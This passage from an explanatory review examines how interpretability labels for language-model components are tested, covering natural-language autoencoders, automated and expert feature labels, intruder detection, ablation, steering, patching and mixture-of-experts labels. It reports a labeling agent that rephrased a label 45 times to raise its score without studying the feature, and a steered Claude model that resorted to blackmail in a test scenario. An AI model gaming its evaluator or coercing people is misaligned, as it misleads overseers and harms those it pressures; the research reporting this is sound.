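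Some false claims may be accurate reports of a model's mistakes, because the judge in these studies compares claims with the text, while an NLA is supposed to describe the model. For example, "The user is Russian" was false, or at least unsupported, as a statement about the prompt, but it seems to have been true of what the model had inferred. This can hardly account for 92% of claims, though, and invented quotations are difficult to defend this way.

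Researchers have since tried to make the descriptions more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two descriptions can lead to the same best guess about an activation while fitting different ranges of activations. A reward based on that single guess gives both the same score. Their system, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description, which limited the growth of false claims in three model families. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found ways to reduce false claims and to let an NLA use several layers and tokens. In their work, long training could make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, so more training on reconstruction doesn't always make an NLA more useful in practice. *Train the Model, Not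 the Reader* (2026) judges descriptions one claim at a time. Some of its tests use stories built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation could contain.

### Careful labels with low scores

Labels can also score badly even when they seem right. Parkhamchuk and Payne started by looking for faults in ordinary automated labels. They used Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling library, with Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They checked by hand whether each label covered most of the feature's activity, held up on edge cases, had clear boundaries, mentioned any clear effect the feature had on the output, and was short enough to use. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

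| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the trigger of a feature better explained by its effect on the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature active on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and times for a feature about event announcements |

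The last three labels were correct but hard to use. Sixteen of the 50 were wrong or misleading in some way. Parkhamchuk and Payne made these judgments themselves, and another reader might classify some labels differently.

To get better labels, they built an agent that could investigate a feature much as a researcher would, by writing texts to test a hypothesis, looking for counterexamples, steering the model, and revising its label. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels using the tools on Neuronpedia, including steering. They then scored all three sets of labels on 27 features.

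| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 feature |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 features |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to active texts than to inactive ones, according to a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The experts did almost as well as the others on this score, but they lost nearly all their points on the two tests in which a judge has to apply the label as a rule.

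Parkhamchuk and Payne think this happened because careful labels are harder for the judge to apply. Weaker examples make up more than 98% of a feature's activity and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so an expert who has looked at both adds qualifications to the label. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this label scored 59%.

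This example supports their explanation quite strongly. The expert's label includes "so far", so every text that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's. The other phrases in the expert's label are rare, so they shouldn't have led the judge to accept many inactive texts. The score could hardly have dropped this much unless the judge rejected texts that plainly fit the label.

Other low scores have a different cause. In the table, the feature that predicts words related to applications scored 55% on detection with the expert's label and 85.5% with Delphi's. The expert had described the feature's effect on the output, which detection doesn't measure, so the low score is no evidence against that label.

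Many of the experts' labels may still have been worse. Experts can be wrong too, especially if they see a pattern in a handful of examples and then add exceptions to protect it. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the experts' labels were better by their five criteria, but the experts had written the labels to meet those criteria, and nobody compared the labels blind. Paulo and colleagues had found that a person's labels scored about the same as language models' labels, so the tests don't penalize people's labels in general. One of the 27 expert labels, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored only 30.5% on detection. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but someone else would need to repeat that test before anyone could conclude that the judge's error caused the low score.

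A better comparison would have a language model write texts to match each label, without being told who wrote the label, and then test the labels on those texts. It would also use a stronger judge than Haiku 4.5. I suspect the experts would do much better, but the two clear cases above aren't enough to judge the other 25.

The agent's behavior is a more general reason to distrust high scores. For one feature, it rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature further. Its labels also became more like Delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, because such labels scored higher. A simple program that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both the agent and Delphi. Once a labeler can see the score and try again, the score partly measures how well the wording suits the judge. Scoring the final label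 with a different judge would reduce this problem.

### Scoring a feature without a label

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features limit the scores. The best label averaged 91.6% for the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, but 76.7% for the five with the most scattered activity. Perhaps no short label would fit the scattered ones. A low score could mean either that the label is bad or that the feature has no coherent meaning.

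*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates the two possibilities by leaving out the label. In its main test, intruder detection, a person or language model sees five short texts. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The person or model tries to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If the four texts have something recognizable in common, the intruder should stand out, even if nobody can put what they share into words.

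Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from SAEs on SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other four texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activity. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can do most of this testing in place of people.

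They also developed a cheaper version, example embedding scoring. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program checks whether a new active text q is closer to other active texts than to inactive ones:

Δ = average cos(q, e⁺) − average cos(q, e⁻),

where e⁺ stands for the active examples, e⁻ for the inactive ones, and cos for cosine similarity. The program does the reverse for a new inactive text and combines the results into a score for the feature. Ordinary embedding models did poorly at this, probably because they didn't understand the brackets around the active tokens. After some additional training, the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results on intruder detection.

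These tests help to interpret a label's score. If people can easily find the intruder but the label does badly on detection, the feature is coherent, and the problem is probably the label or the judge's ability to apply it. If both scores are low, the feature itself may be the problem, and writing another label is unlikely to help. The human intruder scores had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, so the two kinds of test should disagree on many features. Running intruder detection on Parkhamchuk and Payne's 27 features would show which of the experts' low scores came from coherent features.

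A meaningful feature can still get a low intruder score. The texts are only 32 tokens long, which hides longer patterns, and a feature defined by its effect on the output may have triggers that look unrelated. A high score is also limited evidence, because the intruder is usually an unrelated text, so the test can't distinguish a feature for deception from one for crime stories in general. A feature active only on the word "dog" would pass easily even in a network with random weights, so intruder scores need the same random baselines as label scores.

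## Does changing the component do what the label says?

The detection, fuzzing and intruder tests compare a label with the component's activity without changing the model, so they can't check the effect claim or the use claim, which concern what the component does to the rest of the model. Checking those claims requires changing the component and looking at the output.

### Ablation, steering and patching

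Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on an unrelated text (resample ablation). If the model then gets worse at whatever the label describes, it was relying on the component for those inputs. Ablation therefore mainly tests the use claim.

Steering tests a label's claim about a component's effect. If a developer strengthens a "conciseness" direction and the answers become more concise, the direction can make answers concise, though the model may never use it that way without steering.

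Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation from that run, start a new run on "The Colosseum is in", and insert the saved activation. If the model now writes "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where a landmark is. To patch a single direction v of length 1 from input A into input B, they replace only the part of the activations that lies along v:

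h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v.

Patching comes closest to testing the use claim because it inserts a value the model computed itself. It can also test specificity if the two inputs are well chosen. For example, if they differ in conciseness but have the same length, length can't explain the effect.

### Keeping what the SAE missed

Editing an SAE feature brings an extra difficulty, because the SAE never reproduces the activations perfectly. If e is the part it misses, then

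h = b + Dz + e.

To edit a feature, researchers change the strengths from z to z′. The crude method puts b + Dz′ back into the model, which changes the feature but also deletes e. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding e back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e.

Since e = h − b − Dz, this simplifies to

h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

Researchers can leave the original activations in place and add only the change in the features. For example, lowering one feature from 5 to 0 means subtracting five times its direction from the activations.

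Suppose h = (4, 3), b is zero, and the SAE has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths 4 and 2. The reconstruction is (4, 2) and the error is (0, 1). Let the model's output be the first number plus twice the second.

| Edit | Activations | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 10 | 0 |
| Ablate the first feature, keep the error | (0, 3) | 6 | −4 |
| Ablate the first feature, drop the error | (0, 2) | 4 | −6 |
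| Change no feature, drop the error | (4, 2) | 8 | −2 |

The crude method makes the feature's effect look 50% larger than it is. The last row shows a null edit, in which researchers run the whole procedure without changing any feature, to measure the damage done by the reconstruction alone. In this example, subtracting the 2 from the 6 gives the right answer, but real networks aren't linear, so it is safer to keep the reconstruction error. A null edit then leaves the model unchanged.

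The edited activations may be unrealistic even when the error is kept. The model might never produce anything like (0, 3) on real text, so its response to such a state may be little evidence of how it normally works.

### Labels that predict activity but not effects

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by observation and intervention. The observational test used 300 neurons from the best-labeled 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words and phrases that fit their labels, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fit the labels. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

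For their intervention test, Huang and colleagues needed tasks that depend on the labeled concept. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran tests like this on groups of neurons with similar labels, about numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting miles, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals.

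On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers worked better than chance. Changing neurons that were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others had a much larger effect than changing those chosen by label or at random. The tasks could therefore detect an effect, and the labels mostly pointed to the wrong neurons.

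The labels were only about half right about activity, so this isn't a clean case of labels that were right about activity and wrong about effects. The swap is also a demanding test. If a neuron is equally active on every year, it has the same value for 2000 as for 2023, so swapping the values changes nothing, even if the model uses the neuron to recognize that it is reading a year. The label "years" would be true of such a neuron, and ablation would be a fairer test of it.

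Paulo and colleagues score labels that describe effects. For each prompt, the model writes one text normally and another while researchers intervene on the feature. A language model then reads each text, and the score measures how much more probable the label becomes:

S = average of [log p(label | edited text) − log p(label | normal text)].

If the probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, and that effect is very easy to describe. So Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only at equal strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention.

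In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, labels for real features had higher intervention scores than labels for an untrained SAE's features or labels assigned to real features at random. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Discarding features with low fuzzing scores will therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe, like the one that makes Gemma write about reputation. The intervention score doesn't penalize side effects. If a feature labeled "reputation" also made the model write about money, the label could still become more probable.

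Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that can't be distinguished by the usual evidence. Both are active when a Claude model is asked the color of grass, both are active on the word "green" in similar texts, and both promote tokens for green. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect. The results differ because the two features influence different later features. The one that didn't affect the grass answer is connected to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. "Green" was a fair label for both features, but it didn't indicate which questions each would affect.

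The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's response to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. Always putting the right feature first would score 0, and a random order would score 0.5 on average.

| What Opus saw | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
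| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The evidence behind most labels here was barely better than guessing. There were only ten groups, and they were deliberately hard, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features. But the problem also arises in safety work. Researchers strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario. The others seemed to be about discussing desperation.

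### When the edit works by an unusual route

An edit can have exactly the effect we would predict from the label and still mislead us about what the model normally does, as in the three-number example. Makelov and colleagues show that this can happen even in a layer that contributes nothing to the answer.

Suppose a layer's activations are two numbers. Later layers ignore the first and respond to the second. The activations are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B. The second number is zero on both inputs, so any difference between the model's answers must come from elsewhere in the model. Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The dot products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activations are

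(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither input, so the answer may change. Copying the whole layer from A instead gives (1, 0), which leaves the second number at zero and has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Patching along a mixture of the two activates the dormant direction because the inputs differ along the disconnected one.

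They found a case of this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The next word should be "Mary". They used an optimizer to search one feed-forward block for a direction that carried the order of the names. Patching that direction from a sentence with the names reversed was meant to make the model favor "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed.

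| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that affects the block's output | 13.5% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% |

Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half. Many disconnected directions were available to the optimizer because the block compresses 3,072 internal numbers to 768, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions that have no effect on its output. Patching isn't always misleading in this way. A direction found by the same method in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average, and still removed 127.5% without its disconnected part.

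Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part, because a model's activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore. Their example is a tiny network with hidden numbers (x, 0, x), whose output is the third number plus twice the second. The third number carries the input, but when they remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so this test would count a genuine direction as an illusion.

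That calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. When the part is rescaled to that length, the patch has its full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction in this network, because the output depends on the hidden numbers only through a single direction, so the example can't show whether the test works. The general point about disconnected parts still holds, as does the advice not to rely on this test alone.

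Wu and colleagues also note that changing the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to this answer, so a change to one part matters if it removes half of the model's preference for the answer, even if the answer stays the same.

Comparing the direction with the whole block gives better evidence about the label than either argument. If the direction normally carried the order of the names, copying the whole block should have copied that information too. The block could contain two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because most blocks between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair.

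### When ablation changes too little

Ablation can also cause the opposite error, making a component seem less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this also happens with single attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) on ordinary text. In one example from the paper, a head's output adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2 because changes later in the model make up the other 0.3.

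When a head was removed, the rest of the model usually made up for only part of its effect. The amount of this repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head's contribution tends to make the activations smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left.

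Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain much of the apparent repair without any backup that switches on. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons by degrees, from λ = 1 (normal) through 0 (halfway between a true statement and its false counterpart) to −1 (the value for the opposite statement). Within that range, the contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

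E(λ) = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 at the halfway point and 4 when the signal is reversed. The component was pushing against the main neurons all along, and the ablation only removed what it was responding to, although the result looks like a backup taking over. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. But that choice makes the result more relevant to labels, because all of these directions could have been labeled "truth" from their tokens, and many of them worked against the correct verdict.

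On the same scale, setting an activation to zero can reverse or strengthen the signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so the halfway point is 4. On the true statement, zero corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, zero corresponds to λ = 2, which doubles the signal and would make the model more confident that the statement is false. Setting the activation to 4 in both cases would remove the difference.

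An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against the claim that the model uses the component, because other components may compensate. The evidence is stronger if researchers also ablate the components most likely to compensate, as with the three interchangeable features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*.

### Controlling for the size of the push

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output. Lamsiyah and colleagues list controls for this, including random vectors of the same length and replacement values that occur naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies both controls to function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task. Researchers build them by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate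 the task.

Shih and colleagues asked a Llama model to translate English into Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. A second version shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might be followed by "gato". The researchers then tried to get each model to perform its task again on 64 new shuffled prompts. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in the unshuffled prompt's activations at the last token, in the chosen layer and every later one.

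| Edit at one layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector, at its usual strength | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Structured directions of the same length | −0.316 to 0.085, including the random one | 0.612 to 0.665 |
| A random direction of the same length | within the range above | 0.175 |
| The task's own vector, at natural size | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| The correct prompt's own activations | −0.015 | 0.014 |

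In Llama, only the task's vector produced the effect among the directions tested. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well. Two were differences between the activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success doesn't count against the label. The third was the vector for a different task. Without that comparison, "past tense" would have looked like a good label for the Qwen vector, because adding that vector did produce past tenses.

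The bottom two rows concern the use claim. The vectors were 26 times as long as the typical natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen, and they did almost nothing when scaled down to natural size. Steering evidently didn't recreate the state the correct prompt produces at that layer. But copying in the real activations at that layer also failed, so the information the model needs is probably spread over several layers or tokens, and perhaps no natural-sized edit at this one place would be enough. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

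They also describe an edit that passes a much stricter test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the current state after each one. Then they changed the model's internal record of the state without changing the written text. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar control edits in other directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A vector that merely pushed the model toward a particular answer could not have done that, so this is good evidence that the model uses the component as its record of the state. Few labels describe anything with such exact rules, so a test like this would be hard to design for a label like "deception".

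The last control is to measure off-target effects. After steering for a trait, researchers can check whether the model still writes fluently, has lost other abilities, or has changed just as much in a competing trait. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a bad result weakens the claim that steering affects the intended trait specifically, but the claim that it affects that trait at all can still hold.

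### The same edit on different prompts

An average effect can also hide large differences between prompts. If steering makes a behavior 20 percentage points more likely on 70 prompts and 10 points less likely on another 30, the average is a gain of 11 points, but steering has the opposite of the labeled effect on those 30.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes of this variation in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The vectors came from differences between activations on answers that showed the behavior and answers that didn't. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both before steering. Braun concludes that a single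 direction is a poor approximation of some behaviors.

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a particular vector is the model's own direction for a behavior.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's steering demonstrations with SAE features on Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced the basic result. When they strengthened a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But success depended on the feature, the layer and the strength. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering in late layers often had little effect. Because they worked from selected examples,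 their results show that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

The strengths they needed also varied, from 2 for the coffee feature to 15 for one labeled as about lists. They describe a coefficient c as changing a feature's strength from z to z + cz. A coefficient of −1 therefore ablates the feature, and −20 sets it to −19 times its normal strength, which the SAE would never produce.

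Some of their interventions showed what was wrong with a label. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it with a coefficient of −20 in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a "casket" instead of a "coffin", so the feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" rather than to the drink or the burial. Intervening on another feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. In both cases, the effect matched what the feature was active on better than it matched the label.

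Two other features, in different layers of the same model, had exactly the same label, "references to coffee". The three were active on different parts of the same text about coffee and changed the model's output in different ways, so a developer who chose one by its label could not have predicted its effect.

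## Do the labels on experts in mixture-of-experts models hold up?

The word "expert" is a wishful mnemonic of the kind McDermott complained about. It suggests that each sub-network specializes in a subject, such as biology or law, so people tend to have a label in mind before they look at what any expert does.

Researchers usually look for experts that specialize by subject by running texts on different subjects through the model and counting how often the router picks each expert. The counts differ between subjects in many models, but not all. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) note in *RouterInterp* that the developers of Mixtral, an early open model, saw no obvious pattern by topic.

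Even a large difference is weak support for a label. OLMoE, a small open model popular in this research, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight per token, so the average expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. Suppose one expert processes 25% of the tokens in biology texts, and biology makes up 3% of the corpus. If the expert's overall load is average, the share of its tokens that come from biology is

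0.25 × 0.03 / 0.125 = 0.06.

This expert is twice as active on biology as on text in general, yet 94% of the tokens it processes come from other text. The counts also can't show whether the router responds to the subject or just to biology words, or how much the expert contributes on the tokens it gets.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specializing in a subject or simply detecting tokens. To find where an expert matters most, they multiplied the router's weight for the expert by the length of the expert's output vector. They included the length because the router can pick an expert whose output is close to zero.

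They labeled roughly 1,100 experts, covering every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two larger models, ERNIE-4.5-21B and Qwen3-30B. For each expert, Gemini 3 Flash was given 20 snippets of 32 tokens in which the expert's activity peaked, along with the tokens the expert most promoted there, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. It then judged 20 new snippets against the label, ten from the expert's peaks and ten in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many for Qwen exceeded 0.9. The label about closing LaTeX environments scored 1.0.

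These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that always answers "active" gets an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of texts that are active. That is 0.67 when p is one half. The selection of snippets is a bigger problem. Herbst and colleagues collected two million tokens, or about 62,500 snippets, and kept the 40 snippets with the highest peaks for each expert. In OLMoE, an expert is active on an average of four tokens per snippet, so a label written and tested on only those 40 may describe very little of what the expert does.

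One of the researchers' case studies shows that a wrong label can score well. An expert in layer 9 of OLMoE had the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 score of 0.88. After looking more closely, the researchers concluded that the expert detects recurring letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa", largely regardless of meaning. Its strongest activations include the "uru" in GuruFocus, the name of an investment website.

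Labels that were too narrow did badly, as they should. The label "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs" came from a few striking examples such as "defeat" and "dominate", but the expert also promoted ordinary verbs like "pull" and "call". As a result, the judge recognized only one of the ten active snippets.

### The trigger-target test

Herbst and colleagues also tested how the experts affect the model's output. They picked ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 test cases per expert, 600 in total, using only the expert's label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

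For each case, they calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed directly to the target word's score, then ranked the experts by this number. The contribution is roughly the dot product v · w, where v is the vector the expert adds to the residual stream and w is the direction the model's last step uses to score the target word. In most cases, the labeled expert came first or was among the top eight. On control prompts written for other experts, the router left the labeled expert unused 80% of the time.

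Only part of this result shows more than which experts the router picks. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so any expert that the router picks and that pushes toward the target at all ranks in the top eight. The control figure is also unremarkable, since the average expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt is still good evidence that many labels predict when the router will pick an expert. The cases where an expert ranked first are better evidence about the output, although the labeler had already seen which tokens each expert promotes, calculated in nearly the same way.

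The test does not show that the model depends on the expert. Herbst and colleagues say that it captures "the true causal mechanics of the model", but they never removed or changed an expert. The dot product leaves out what later layers do with the expert's output, which matters for an expert in layer 4 of 16. It also can't show whether other experts would compensate for a removal. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations in their impact statement, and the 600 cases would be a good place to start. If a label is right about the expert's role, removing the expert should make the target less likely on its own prompts and have little effect on the controls.

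*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The expert clearly affects this prediction, but the researchers picked it because it had the highest routing weight on this prompt. To support a medical label, they would also need to show that removing it harms predictions less in sentences about other subjects.

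### One expert, many unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues think each expert serves a union of unrelated, fine-grained features, so looking for one theme per expert is a mistake. One expert they examined is active on C/C++ preprocessor directives and on herbs and spices. Another is active on medical conditions and on electronic components.

They give two reasons to expect this. First, features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, which favors grouping spices with code rather than with recipes. Second, training includes load balancing, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can only do this by spreading each subject over many experts.

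To test the idea, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted each expert's activity, had a language model label them, and sorted the labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty features placed at random would occupy about

50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having a single theme. Lasy and colleagues say that a true subject specialist would have all its features in one cluster, which is too strict, because features for anatomy, drugs and hospital billing could easily land in three. The measurement also relies on feature labels, and some of those will be wrong, which would make an expert look more scattered than it is.

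Their method, RouterInterp, writes an expert's label from examples grouped by feature, using up to 45 features per expert. They tested it on snippets of ordinary text: 15 contained a token that the router sent to the expert, and 85 did not. The judge also had to be stricter and could not accept a snippet just because it contained a typical word. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
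|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp label | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Label from the expert's peaks, following Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, labels from Herbst and colleagues' method did worse than a list of tokens, and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow. RouterInterp labels did better, though part of the gain may come from their length, since a description that covers dozens of features can include more cases. They are still far from reliable. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, only 47% of the snippets that the judge accepted activated the expert.

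### The same few experts for every subject

A label such as "biology" would also be wrong if the model used the same experts for everything. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report something close to that in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains and averaged the router's weights for each domain. They then looked in every layer for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains and whose rank hardly varied. They call this group a standing committee.

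In the highlighted layers, each committee had two to five experts. These experts received 61% to 71% of the total routing weight in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 51% to 67% in Qwen3-30B, but only 30% to 44% in OLMoE. The claim that a committee receives most of the weight therefore fails for OLMoE. Committee members were often active on words like "which", "suppose" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

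The researchers read the router's weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways whatever their subject, so some committee members may specialize in the position just before an answer. The researchers also analyzed ordinary web text, but their main evidence comes from the multiple-choice questions.

When the researchers suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer at all. Scores that far below guessing suggest that the model broke down more generally, and the researchers did not compare the result with removing other experts. The committee's members carry most of the layer's routing weight, so suppressing them should do severe damage whether or not they coordinate reasoning, as the researchers suggest they do.

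Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation for such committees. A router computes its scores by multiplying the activations h by a matrix P, so for any two tokens

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar scores and mostly the same experts. If all exam questions share something in their activations, such as their grammar, they will share experts too. The reverse does not hold, because P reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen scores, and very different activations can end up with the same ones.

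This argument is compatible with subject labels. If biology texts have similar activations, they will go to similar experts, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that texts from different datasets tended to use different experts. Their other experiments are harder to reconcile with simple labels. They ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. The router seems to respond about as much to how a solution is written as to which problem it solves.

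Expert use can also change when a model goes from processing a prompt to generating an answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and an article about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts, but different experts became active as the model generated its answer to the question. A label based only on prompts could miss most of what an expert in these layers does.

### Boosting and removing experts

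Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their question with a yes. They score each expert e for a domain D by

P(e | D) × [P(important | e) − P(common | e)].

An expert's score for a domain is how often it is active on the domain's texts, multiplied by the difference between the share of its tokens that strongly affect the model's loss and the share that do not. Tripling the router's weight for the top-scoring expert improved all ten tested models on a sample of mathematics questions, by 3% to 45%.

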